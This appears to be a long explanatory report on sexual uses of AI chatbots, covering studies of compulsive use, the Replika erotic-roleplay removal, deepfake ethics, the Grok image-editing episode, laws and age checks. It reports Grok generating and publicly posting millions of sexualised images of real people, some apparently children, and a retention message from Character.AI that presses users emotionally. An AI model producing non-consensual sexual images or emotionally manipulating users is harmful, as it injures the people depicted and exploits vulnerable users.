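Sex surveys have tended to cover older technology, so they don't show how many people use chatbots sexually. *Do People Dream of Sex with Androids?* cites a German survey with a final sample of 3,564 people, of whom 66 percent used pornography, about 30 percent sexted and 3.9 percent had used a sex doll or robot. In a 2025 survey by Brian Willoughby and colleagues at Brigham Young University, about one in five American adults had chatted with an AI system meant to simulate a romantic partner, though those chats weren't necessarily sexual.

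An endless supply of pornography is hardly new, but an endless supply of exactly what the user asked for is. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, think that this combination explains much compulsive use. They collected Reddit posts and comments from 14 communities and analysed 334 in which people described their own addictive use of chatbots. They found three patterns:

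- In escapist roleplay (125 entries), the user prefers invented worlds to daily life.
- In pseudosocial companionship (86 entries), the user becomes attached to a chatbot as if to a friend or lover.
- In the epistemic rabbit hole (13 entries), the user can't stop asking questions.

Sexual use appeared in 23 entries. People described sexual gratification mixed with a feeling of being included or wanted, and some valued being able to explore interests they would be ashamed to mention elsewhere. Two said they couldn't find what they wanted on pornography sites. But the researchers did not make sexual use a fourth type, because it wasn't strongly tied to any one pattern. They regard it as one use of chatbots that, like others, can become compulsive.

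If sexual compulsion is mostly a form of compulsive roleplay or attachment, banning erotica would leave most of the problem in place, since more than nine in ten of the accounts were about something other than sex. Shame may have kept some people from mentioning sex, so the true proportion of sexual cases could be higher.

Many people also fear escalation, in which a user needs ever more to get the same effect. Shen and colleagues did not find that users needed more and more hours, the usual form of escalation. Users more often widened their use, opening several conversations at once or turning to chatbots for new purposes. These findings provide little evidence about whether sexual requests become more extreme. A chatbot removes one obstacle to that because it can always write the next step, but a user who gets exactly what he wants may have less reason to keep searching.

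Advice from people who had tried to stop roleplaying suggests that the interactive form matters. Nearly everyone who replaced escapist roleplay with hobbies or other outlets found it helpful (18 of 19 entries). One user recommended that people who liked romantic or sexual characters try reading or writing fiction instead. For that user, at least, static material seems to have been easier to stop using.

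None of this shows how common compulsive use is, because the researchers searched for people who talked about addiction. They also relied on users' own accounts, and they acknowledge that some critics doubt chatbot addiction exists as a disorder. Of the 197 entries that reported symptoms, 63 described conflict with work, study or other parts of life. The Character.AI study has similar limits. Several users in it posted screenshots from screen-time trackers that attributed more than 19 hours a day to the app. Another user spent almost seven hours a day on it hoping to cure their loneliness, but felt lonelier. One was grateful that the bots had drawn them away from more damaging addictions.

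Chatbot companies can make it harder for users to leave. Anyone who tries to delete a Character.AI account sees a warning that they will lose, among other things, "the love that we shared". A site that hosts static pornography can't make that appeal. Character.AI could remove the warning without changing the sexual content.

### Telling compulsion from guilt

People can feel addicted to pornography even if they seldom use it. The American psychologist Joshua Grubbs and his colleagues found in *Transgression as Addiction* (2015) that religious people were more likely to consider themselves addicted to pornography, mainly because they disapproved of it morally rather than because they used it more. In a related study that followed some participants for a year, people who thought they were addicted became more distressed, and how much pornography they used had little to do with it.

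Grubbs later described two ways pornography use can become a problem. In the first, a person loses control of the habit, and it damages his work, health or relationships. In the second, he believes that using pornography is wrong, and the conflict makes him miserable even if he does it rarely. Similarly, under the World Health Organization's diagnostic manual, distress that comes entirely from moral disapproval is not enough for a diagnosis of compulsive sexual behaviour disorder.

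A man who spends half an hour a month on erotic roleplay and believes it is a sin might say he feels addicted. Another who does it for five hours a day and has lost his job might not, because he sees nothing wrong with it. A survey that asked only whether they felt addicted might therefore count the first man and miss the second. The two also need different help. The first may need to change either his habit or his beliefs about it, and a warning about addiction could make him feel worse.

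The same person can have both a compulsion and a moral conflict, so guilt doesn't prove that someone is in control of their use. Shen and colleagues quote a user who reinstalled an app in a doctor's waiting room for a violent sexual roleplay, enjoyed it, then felt guilty and sick and deleted the app. This could be a compulsion, a moral conflict or both. Chatbots may add a kind of shame that Grubbs did not study, since a person with no religious objection to erotica may still be embarrassed to have fallen for a chatbot.

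Guilt also complicates the argument for restriction. If a user feels guilty partly because the people around him find erotic chatbots disgusting, a ban justified by his guilt would rest partly on their disapproval, which is the kind of external preference Dworkin wanted to exclude.

### When Replika removed erotic roleplay

Until early 2023, Replika offered erotic roleplay to paying subscribers. On 3 February, the Italian data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company tightened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay worldwide without warning. Companions that had flirted with users now replied "let's change the subject". On 24 March, the company let users who had joined before February restore their old companions, including the erotic roleplay.

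*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) used software to sort 12,793 posts from Replika's Reddit communities in January and February 2023 by tone. This was a natural experiment because a regulator's order, rather than the users' own choice, determined when they stopped using interactive erotica.

| | Before 3 February | After |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
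| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts with mental-health terms | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The share of negative posts did not rise in the same weeks of 2022 or around another Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor ordinary complaints about updates explain the change. The mental-health posts are weaker evidence. Their number rose almost sixteenfold, but people were posting far more overall, and their share of all posts rose about fivefold, to well under one percent. The forum's moderators had also begun to post links to suicide-prevention services, which may have prompted people to write about the subject. The most upset users were also probably the most likely to post.

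Many users felt that a familiar character had turned cold or disappeared. De Freitas and colleagues read 100 posts that the software had labelled sad and found that in 60 of them users blamed changes in the companion, and in 40 of those they described losing it altogether. Some users of the free version, who had never had erotic roleplay, also complained that their companion's personality had changed. The event therefore can't show how much of the distress came from losing erotica and how much from feeling rejected by a character the user was fond of.

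In a later experiment, researchers tried to isolate the effect of the rejection by asking 320 users of various companion apps to imagine an update. Some read that their companion had become cold and rejected attempts to spend time together, and others read that nothing had changed. Those who imagined the cold companion rated their mourning at 51 out of 100 on average, compared with 8 for the others. An option to restore the old companion lowered the figure to 39. Because the scenario didn't mention sex, the result suggests that a change of personality alone can cause much of the distress, although people may misjudge how they would feel.

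People grieve for good marriages and for pets, so these users' grief does not show that erotic roleplay had been bad for them. The episode does show that a company harms users when it offers erotica and then removes it, a harm it would avoid by never offering it. The company and the regulator caused this harm, so it is not an external effect of anyone's use. Still, a rule meant to protect minors can hurt adults who have done nothing wrong, especially if it takes effect overnight.

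Static pornography has no close equivalent. If a site deletes a film, its viewers can watch another, and they won't feel rejected by the film.

The episode could also have tested whether companions displace time with other people. If they do, some users should have spent more time with friends or partners in the weeks after the removal. De Freitas and colleagues analysed users' posts, which can't show this. A survey of the users' partners that spring might have been more informative.

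### The OpenAI and MIT trial

The largest randomised trial on attachment to chatbots did not test erotica. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics (such as what they felt most grateful for), impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

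*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Its preregistered questions compared the chatbot's two voices and the types of conversation. At equal usage, people who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. People assigned to personal topics became slightly lonelier than those who could choose their own, but also less dependent on the chatbot.

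The best-known result is that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the four weeks, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot, even after adjustment for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so someone whose friends had moved away that month might have talked more because he was lonely. Average loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so either change could have been seasonal.

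Two smaller findings are relevant to erotic roleplay. Text led to more emotional conversation and self-disclosure than voice did. Fang and colleagues suggest that readers may imagine whatever voice or personality they like best. If so, written roleplay may be no safer than a talking companion. In an exploratory analysis, people whose chatbot had a voice of the opposite sex also finished the study lonelier and more dependent. The researchers had assigned the voices at random, but this was one of many comparisons and needs to be replicated.

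Participants used the chatbot for just over five minutes a day on average, and the heaviest user for about 28 minutes. Most had never tried a companion app. The trial is a reason to watch heavy users closely. OpenAI's advisers have since warned about dependence in connection with erotica, but the trial can't show whether sexual content adds to that danger.

### When harm to the user reaches other people

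A man who loses sleep to erotic roleplay harms himself. On Mill's account, the roleplay becomes other people's business when it leads him to break a definite duty to one of them.

A user's partner is the person most likely to claim harm from interactive erotica. She may accept that he watches pornographic films but still regard a chatbot romance as infidelity, because he confides in the character, perhaps about her, and returns to the same one every night. He may also spend their shared money on it. But a partner who wants less sex than he does may be relieved if he stops asking for it. None of the studies described here questioned users' partners, so the size of either effect is unknown.

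Evidence on friends and relatives is only a little better. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024) surveyed users of companion chatbots and found that heavier users had smaller social networks. They may have neglected their friends, or they may have turned to chatbots because they had few friends. Longer sessions were not directly associated with greater loneliness. One group scored high on problematic use but seemed fulfilled, which suggests that dependence does not always make people miserable, though their families might have seen the effects differently.

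Nobody knows how often users neglect their children for a chatbot. Kieserman and colleagues think many of the self-described addicts on Reddit are young, because the posts mention missed classes and homework. Students who fail a test mostly harm themselves, and few of them have children. A single person who gives up dating doesn't wrong anybody, since the partner he might have met had no claim on him.

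Health costs are a weaker case. If compulsive users need therapy, taxpayers or other insured people may pay for it, but they also pay for skiing accidents. If shared costs were enough to make conduct a public concern, almost no conduct would be private. The argument would be stronger if the cost were large, but nobody has estimated it.

### A trial of interactive and static erotica

No trial that directly compares the two seems to have appeared by October 2026. One could start with adults who already use erotica, so that the researchers would not be introducing anybody to it, and recruit their partners as well where both are willing. It would randomly divide the participants into five groups:

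| Group | Replies as a partner | Fits the user's tastes | Remembers past sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent erotic companion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Erotic roleplay that starts afresh each time | Yes | Yes | No |
| Erotic story written at the user's request | No | Yes | No |
| Erotic story written for somebody else | No | No | No |
| Word games without AI | No | No | No |

Each erotic group differs from the one below it in only one column. If the companion group became more attached than the group whose roleplay starts over each time, memory would be the likely cause. Comparing the last two groups would show the effect of reading any erotica. To study refusal, the researchers could have half the characters in the first two groups sometimes decline an advance.

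The word games serve as a control because people may change simply from being in a study. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot, but loneliness also fell over the week in the control group, perhaps because the daily check-ins felt caring. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) studied Replika using a control group without AI, and monitored participants to make sure they did their task every day.

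For the first three months, all participants would spend the same time on the task, say 15 minutes a day. This avoids a problem in the OpenAI and MIT trial, where nobody could tell whether long use caused loneliness or the reverse. For the next three months, participants could use the material as much as they liked. If the interactive groups then used it far more than the others, that would be direct evidence that the format encourages heavy use.

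Participants would report on loneliness, dependence and lost sleep or work, and their partners would separately report on the relationship and any sexual pressure. Everyone would also read short accounts of sexual encounters and judge whether each person had agreed, to test whether roleplay makes people worse at recognising a refusal. A questionnaire at the start would measure moral disapproval, so that researchers could distinguish guilt from loss of control.

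The number of participants depends on how small an effect the researchers want to find. For an outcome such as loneliness, the usual formula for each group is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

where *d* is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. The constants allow a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and give an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. For a small effect, with *d* at 0.2, this gives 392 people per group, or 1,960 in all. That is about twice the size of the OpenAI and MIT trial, but possible.

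The trial would be too small to detect an effect on sexual violence. If 1 percent of one group and 1.5 percent of another committed an act of sexual aggression during the trial, and all of them admitted it, detecting the difference would take about 7,700 people in each group. Researchers would instead have to rely on the partners' reports of pressure and the judgements about consent, or on long-term records from a company whose users had agreed to share them.

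Participants who spent six months with the same character might be attached to it by the end. After what happened at Replika, the researchers could hardly justify deleting it on the last day, so they would need to let people keep it or give it up gradually.

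## Sexual depictions of real people

A sexual picture of a real colleague, unlike an erotic story about two invented adults, depicts someone who could object. Without her consent, the picture is not self-regarding, so Mill's argument for leaving private conduct alone doesn't protect it.

How serious her complaint is depends on what the user does with his interest in her:

- He can imagine her. Nothing then exists outside his head, and she can find out only if he tells somebody.
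- He can generate an image and keep it. There is now a file, on his phone or a company's servers, that looks like a photograph of her.
- He can share the image. Other people can copy it, and some may take it for real.
- He can threaten to share it, to get money, sex or silence. This can work even if he has no image, because she can't check, and image generators make the threat easier to believe.

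Hardly anyone defends sharing these fake pictures or threatening to. A woman can lose her reputation or her job when one is shared. *Deepfakes, Deep Harms* (Rini and Cohen, 2022) describes a further wrong, which is that she may have to discuss in public something she would never have chosen to mention in order to deny that the picture is real. Being forced to speak differs from the harm Langton worried about, that pornography could keep a woman's words from doing what she intends.

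Labeling a sexual deepfake as fake would spare the woman depicted some of the harm, but not all of it. Her colleagues may know that the picture is fake and still have seen it. In *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, Mahr (2026) places the central harm in making and circulating the image without consent, rather than in deceiving viewers.

Private generation is harder to judge. If the user never shows anyone the picture, it is not obvious that making it does anything more to the woman depicted than daydreaming about her would.

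### The pervert's dilemma

The philosopher Carl Öhman turned this difficulty into a puzzle in 2020. Suppose a woman posts videos of herself online, and a man feeds them to a program that puts her face on a performer in a pornographic film. Suppose also that she can never find out, and that nobody else can ever see the result. Öhman thought most people would still say that the man had done something wrong, although he admitted he had no data on this. Three claims then seem true, but they can't all be:

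1. It is wrong to make a pornographic deepfake of someone without their consent.
2. It is normally not wrong to have a private sexual fantasy about someone without their consent.
3. Under these conditions, no morally relevant difference exists between the two.

Öhman called this the pervert's dilemma. He rejected two quick objections to the third claim. The first is that a deepfake takes more effort than a fantasy and so shows worse intent. But an elaborate fantasy is no worse than a lazy one, and software now automates most of the work of making a deepfake. The second is that a deepfake, unlike a fantasy, is a physical thing. Öhman couldn't see why that should matter, except that people can share physical things, and his example excludes sharing.

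Öhman answered that the third claim is true of a single video kept private but false of the practice as a whole. Deepfake pornography overwhelmingly shows women and has a mostly male audience. A 2019 study by the security company Deeptrace found that 96 percent of deepfakes were pornographic, and that 99 percent of those used women's faces. Öhman argued that the practice helps to reduce women to sexual objects even if no single video does, just as a heap of sand stays a heap when someone removes a grain. He thought that sexual fantasy is not tied to the oppression of women in the same way.

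Like MacKinnon's objection to pornography, this answer makes it hard to say what any one user has done wrong. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at face value*, adds that it leaves out the person in the video. If the victim were a rich, white, heterosexual man, most people would presumably still think the deepfake wronged him, although it would do little to oppress men.

### Answers based on consent and authority

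Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography, and Consent*, tries to explain the complaint of the person depicted. Agreeing to have sex is not agreeing to be filmed, so a hidden camera in a holiday flat wrongs a couple even if there was nothing wrong with the sex. Benn concludes that making a sexual image of someone requires its own consent. An image can be "of" someone in two ways:

- It looks like her, so that people can identify her.
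- It derives from a photograph of her, even if nobody could recognise her in it.

Editing a photograph doesn't necessarily break the second connection. Someone who adds a filter to a nude photograph still needs the subject's consent. Benn argues that someone who turns an innocent holiday picture into pornography needs it too, even if the subject posted the original herself. With enough editing, the connection can become too weak to require consent, for example if someone uses a single pixel of the photograph to set the skin colour of an invented person.

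This fits how many victims describe what happened to them, and it does not depend on any study of pornography's effects. But the comparison with a hidden camera is imperfect, because the camera reveals what the couple really did. Benn accepts that a deepfake reveals nothing of this kind and does not really intrude into the victim's private affairs. Someone could therefore believe that recording people requires their consent and still doubt that making a deepfake of them does.

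Kirkpatrick tries to answer that doubt with cases in which one person wrongs another without harming them. A trespasser who enters your house and leaves no trace has still wronged you. So has a creditor who steals your chequebook and forges a cheque for exactly the £50 you owe him, because whether to sign was your decision. On this view, a deepfake uses a woman's face to produce a performance that only she had the authority to give. Making an exact synthetic copy of a scene that a pornographic actor really performed would also wrong him, even though viewers would learn nothing new about him.

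To keep this from forbidding too much, Kirkpatrick distinguishes depiction from simulation. A painter or cartoonist may use their own skill to interpret a person, but a deepfake program uses the person's features as raw material. People may therefore show a stranger's photograph to a hairdresser, caricature a politician or fantasise over a yearbook picture.

The distinction has some odd results. A skilled artist could apparently paint a lifelike nude of his colleague without wronging her in this way, though she might mind it as much as the AI version. But someone who put a friend's face into a superhero film as a private joke, without asking, would wrong the friend. Kirkpatrick admits that some people don't share the intuition about private deepfakes and offers the account mainly to those who do.

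Daniel Story and Ryan Jenkins nearly give up the first claim. They think people have a right not to have others tamper with their social identity, roughly who they are in the eyes of others. In their view, sharing a deepfake violates that right, but making one and keeping it private may not be wrong in itself. They still find private deepfakes worrying, partly because a realistic picture may change how the user sees and treats the person, and partly because the software probably has a button for sharing the picture.

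### The risk that a private file gets out

The legal scholars McGlynn and Toparlak (2024), in *Creating Sexually Explicit Deepfakes*, reject the comparison with fantasy on practical grounds. A deepfake is a digital file, which can reach other people by design, by accident or through hacking. No ordinary phone or website meets Öhman's conditions. Even if a user intends to keep the picture to himself, he has exposed his colleague to a risk she never accepted and can't guard against because she doesn't know about it.

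This is the strongest reason for a rule against private generation, because it should also persuade people who think that a deepfake that could never leak would be harmless. It also fits Mill's principle in *On Liberty*, which denies the protection of liberty to conduct that damages someone else or carries a definite risk of doing so. The rule restricts the user only slightly, since he can still have a picture of somebody who doesn't exist.

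A man who makes deepfake pornography should not necessarily go to prison. An article published by FIPA, a Canadian civil-liberties group, argues against new criminal laws on deepfake pornography because they could restrict sexual fantasy and expand the prison system. It cites the clinical psychologist David Ley, who finds that men who make fake pornography are more often motivated by loss, shame, hope or fantasy than by hatred of women. A therapist's patients may not be typical, but if Ley is right, his finding is relevant to how severely courts should treat such men, though the danger to the woman in the picture is the same whatever the motive.

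### Written erotica about a real person

Erotic fiction about real people is much older than AI. Fans of bands and film stars have long written it for one another, calling it real person fiction. Popova compares it with pornographic deepfakes in *Reading out of context*. A writer can describe a celebrity's inner life while making clear that all of it is imagined, and many fans say they separate the character from the private person. Some fans, including people who happily write about fictional characters, still find the practice creepy, according to Lantagne's *When Real People Become Fictional* (2016).

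The arguments against private deepfakes are mostly weaker when applied to text. A story isn't made from a photograph, so it lacks one of Benn's two connections. It has the other if it names the person, but Benn was writing about images and does not settle whether that connection alone would be enough. For Kirkpatrick, a story is a clear case of depiction, at least until a voice mode reads it in an imitation of the person's voice. The practical risk is also smaller. If an erotic story about a colleague leaks, readers will learn something embarrassing about the man who requested it, but few will take it as evidence of what the colleague did.

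But text can do harm in some cases. A believable account of an affair between two named co-workers can spread as a rumour, and a reader who sees only a copied paragraph may not know it is fiction. If the user sends the story to the colleague it depicts, he is harassing her. In interactive erotica, he might spend months with a character modelled on her and begin to expect the real woman to respond as the character does. Nobody appears to have studied whether this happens.

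A company would also struggle to enforce a rule against such stories. It can recognise a famous singer's name, but "Anna from accounts" could be real or invented. It could reasonably refuse sexual stories about people it can identify, and otherwise focus on requests that present the story as fact or mention sending it to somebody. Mahr's point suggests that text can't be fully excused. If deception is not the main harm of a deepfake, a story can still harm a woman who finds it on a public website, even if nobody believes it.

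### How Grok came to undress people in public

At the end of 2025, users of the social network X began producing sexual images of real people on a scale no earlier deepfake site had reached. Elon Musk's company xAI, which owns X and makes the chatbot Grok, had launched an image and video generator called Grok Imagine earlier that year, with a "spicy" mode for adult content. Fortune (2026) reports that the problem grew in late December, when Grok apparently began fulfilling large numbers of requests to alter pictures that other people had posted.

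The new editing feature arrived on 29 December. Two days later Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini, and interest rose sharply. Users replied to photographs of women, and in some cases children, asking Grok to remove their clothes or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the results publicly from its own account. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), counted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds in the nine days from 31 December, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

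Under this design, asking for a picture on X also published it, whereas a man who uses a private "nudifying" app still has to decide whether to share what he makes. The woman pictured could find the image among the replies to her own post, next to the man's request. Many of the women were influencers, musicians or actresses, while others seemed to be ordinary users. One woman told Grok to immediately delete a picture of her because she had not given permission.

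The scale was also new. When Popova studied Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest sites for fake celebrity pornography, it hosted about 2,000 videos. At its peak in 2023 it had 43,000, showing some 3,800 people, according to research that Conger and colleagues cite. The totals for Mr. Deepfakes and Grok aren't equivalent, because the site hosted videos, which were often more explicit than what Grok posted. But people had to seek out Mr. Deepfakes, while many of the victims already had accounts on X.

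X restricted the feature in stages. On 9 January 2026 (Conger and colleagues give the 8th), it limited image generation on X to paying users, which sharply reduced the number of images. Holyrood reported that on 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes, even for paying users. Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

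Neither step covered Grok's separate app and website, where users could still generate sexual content in private. The public humiliation had mostly stopped, but the private generation that Öhman wrote about continued, without the guarantee he had assumed that the pictures would stay private. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that Apple and Google kept the app in their stores, although their policies forbid such apps and they had removed similar ones from other developers. Twenty-eight women's and other advocacy groups had asked them to act.

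Musk at first denied the problem, according to heise online's *Analyses*, before X introduced the restrictions. Authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations, and several countries banned Grok, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. Indonesia and Malaysia were the first to block it, and both later restored access. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. The European Commission opened one on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal images. Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York over sexualised pictures that she said Grok had made of her. Opening the investigations and filing the lawsuit did not decide whether xAI had broken the law.

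### How many images there were

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit that campaigns against online abuse. It drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok produced on X over 11 days from 29 December, so each sampled image represents about 231 on X. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the center's counts.

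| | Found in the sample | Share of the sample | Scaled to all images | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised images of anyone | 12,995 | 65% | 3,002,712 | about ±31,000 |
| Sexualised images that appear to show children | 101 | 0.5% | 23,338 | about ±4,500 |

The last column does not come from the centre. It follows from the usual formula for the margin of error of a share *p* in a random sample of size *n*:

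1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*]

For the second row, *p* is 101 / 20,000, or 0.00505, and the margin is 0.00098, about a tenth of a percentage point. Multiplying the margin by 4.6 million images gives about 4,500, so the true number is probably between 19,000 and 28,000. Because this estimate rests on only 101 pictures, it could be about a fifth too high or too low by chance, whereas the estimate for all sexualised images is precise to about 1 percent. Even 19,000 is a very large number of sexualised images of children for one service to publish in 11 days.

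The margin of sampling error covers only chance differences between the sample and the full set of images, not mistakes in judging age. The centre used AI to sort the images, and a spokesperson said the sample was also manually reviewed, according to South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*. Even a careful reviewer can't be sure whether someone in a picture is 17 or 19. If 20 of the 101 classed as children were young adults, the estimate would fall by about 4,600, slightly more than the margin of sampling error. Any children mistaken for adults would raise the estimate.

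The definition matters more for the larger figure. The centre counted a picture as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes, or with sexual fluids, so an ordinary beach picture would qualify. It also didn't look at the prompts, so the 3 million include pictures of invented people and of people who asked for pictures of themselves, as Musk presumably did. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) describes all 3 million as non-consensual. Many surely were, given how people were using the feature, but the sample can't show what proportion.

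Conger and colleagues used a different method and reached a lower figure, conservatively estimating that at least 41 percent of Grok's images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised pictures of women. They ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through two AI models, one to find pictures of women and the other to classify those as sexual or not, and checked a selection by hand. They left out men, so their figure would be lower even if both teams had defined sexual pictures the same way.

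AI Forensics, another non-profit, analysed 20,000 Grok images from 25 December to 1 January and found that 2 percent showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. That is four times the centre's 0.5 percent, but the two studies covered different dates and defined a young person differently, so the gap doesn't mean that either count is wrong.

Musk sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. A newspaper with its own data and methods also found well over a million sexualised images, so the evidence does not depend only on the centre, which readers might suspect of wanting a damaging result because of the suit. Neither team counted victims, and the image totals don't show how many there were, because many images could show the same woman, whether one user requested them or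 several did.

On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images of children in the sample were still publicly available in posts on X, and people could still open images from deleted posts through their direct URLs.

### What happens to the people depicted

The Indian journalist Rana Ayyub was the target of a fake pornographic video in 2018. Strangers sent her messages asking what she charged for sex, and she went to hospital with anxiety and heart palpitations. She had thought of herself as outspoken, but afterwards she often censored herself, even on subjects unrelated to the video, which also affected her readers.

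Rebecca Umbach and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries. About 2.2 percent said they had been victims of such imagery, and 1.8 percent admitted to victimizing someone else in this way. The first figure is probably too low, because people don't know about images of themselves that stay on someone else's phone. The second may also be too low, because people are reluctant to admit such behavior. The survey also predates the Grok episode.

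Research on distress has mostly covered real photographs along with altered ones. *Not Just 'Revenge Pornography'* (Nicola Henry, Anastasia Powell and Asher Flynn, 2017) surveyed 4,274 Australians aged 16 to 49 and measured psychological distress with a standard questionnaire. About three in four people whose intimate images had been shared scored high enough to suggest moderate or severe depression or anxiety, as did about four in five of those who had received threats. The survey asked people only once, so it can't show how distressed they had been before, and abusive partners may cause distress in many other ways. But the results don't support the idea that a threat is less harmful because nobody has seen the picture yet.

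These surveys can't measure the harm of an image that the victim never discovers. Any harm it does her must be something other than distress, so arguments about private generation have to rely on consent, authority or risk.

### What the law covers

Laws differ mainly on whether making an image is illegal even if the maker shows it to nobody.

The American Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without their consent. This includes a synthetic image that a reasonable person couldn't tell from a real picture. If the person shown is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove these images within 48 hours of a valid request, a duty enforced by the Federal Trade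 Commission. Making an image and keeping it is not an offence under the Act.

In England and Wales, sharing a synthetic intimate image of someone without consent, or threatening to, was already a crime when ministers set out to criminalise making one. They first wanted prosecutors to prove why the defendant had made the image, so a defendant could have claimed that it was a joke or practice with the software. New Statesman (2025) reports that the government moved away from that approach after pressure from campaigners, who thought it placed too high a burden of proof on the prosecution. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, prosecutors must instead show that the person depicted did not consent and that the maker did not reasonably believe otherwise. The new offence, which covers creation alone, came into force in February 2026, soon after the Grok episode.

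The European Union has approached the problem by regulating companies. Its amendments to the AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026 and add bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and CSAM that apply from 2 December, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act regulates AI systems, so its ban can apply to a tool before anyone shares a picture. But it does not impose duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so national law governs the case of the man with the colleague's photograph. A separate EU directive from 2024 requires member states to criminalise sharing such images, and threatening to share them, by June 2027, but does not require them to criminalise private creation.

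| Law | Making an image and keeping it | Sharing it | Threatening to share it | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | No | Yes | Yes | In force |
| Law of England and Wales | Yes | Yes | Yes | In force |
| EU AI Act ban | Covers AI systems, not personal users | No | No | Applies from 2 December 2026 |
| EU directive of 2024 | No | Yes | Yes | Member states have until June 2027 |

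When a user on X asked Grok to undress a woman in a picture, Grok's account publicly posted the result. The American offence therefore depends partly on whether the user, the company or both "published" the image. The English offence covers creating the image, so that question doesn't arise for the user.

The laws also define an intimate image more narrowly than the Center for Countering Digital Hate defined a sexualised one. The American Act requires nudity, sexual fluids or sexually explicit conduct, so it doesn't cover an ordinary bikini picture. English law can also cover images of people in underwear or transparent clothes. An adult user in the United States could therefore have lawfully requested many of the estimated 3 million images, even if the women in them objected.

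All of these rules on intimate images cover only pictures or video. A person who finds an erotic story about herself must rely on older laws against defamation or harassment, which generally help only once someone else has read the story or the writer has used it to harass her.

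## Keeping minors out and what it costs adults

A ban on sexual pictures of a real colleague applies to users of any age, but a rule that permits erotica about invented adults depends on the user's age, because premise 1 of Mill's argument is that the user is an adult. Mill said that his principle did not cover children.

The risk to minors comes from a provider offering erotica to every user it believes is an adult, since it may be wrong about some of them. An adult who reads erotica on their own account does not expose any child to it. Age checks reduce the risk, but they also burden adults, including many who never wanted erotica.

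### Three ways to check an age

The digital-rights group EFF (2026) publishes a guide to the terms for these checks, which people often confuse. "Age assurance" is the general term. It covers age verification, which relies on a document or another outside record; age estimation, which usually means guessing age from a face; and age prediction, which infers age from behaviour.

In a document check, the user photographs a passport or driving licence. Software checks that the document looks genuine, reads the date of birth, and compares the photograph with a live selfie. This is the most exact method because it uses a recorded birth date, but it also needs the most sensitive data and shuts out adults who have no suitable document. A minor can pass with an older relative's help or by using an account an adult has already verified.

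Facial age estimation programs, trained on many faces of known age, estimate a person's age from a picture without needing to identify them. In a 2024 evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, one of the better programs was off by about 3.1 years on average on visa photographs. If its errors follow a bell curve, it would estimate that about 30 percent of 16-year-olds are 18 or older. A site could require an estimated age of 25 instead, which only about 1 percent of 16-year-olds would reach, but about 85 percent of 21-year-olds would also fall short and need to show a document.

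Age prediction requires nothing from the user at first. The provider's model estimates whether someone is under 18 from how they use their account. The estimate depends on past activity, so it is less reliable for new accounts. The model can also mistake an adult for a minor, such as a teacher who spends her evenings on eighth-grade homework. To use this method, the company must draw conclusions about all users from their private activity, including those who never ask for anything sexual.

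### What the 12 percent measures

OpenAI's planned adult mode for ChatGPT depended on age prediction. In March 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that the system had at one point misidentified minors as adults about 12 percent of the time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* describes the figure in the same way, so it is a share of minors, not of all users.

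About 100 million people under 18 were using ChatGPT each week, and 12 percent of them is 12 million. The 12 percent could not plausibly be minors' share of the accounts classed as adult. With 900 million adults on the service, that would require about 123 million minors, more than the 100 million who used it.

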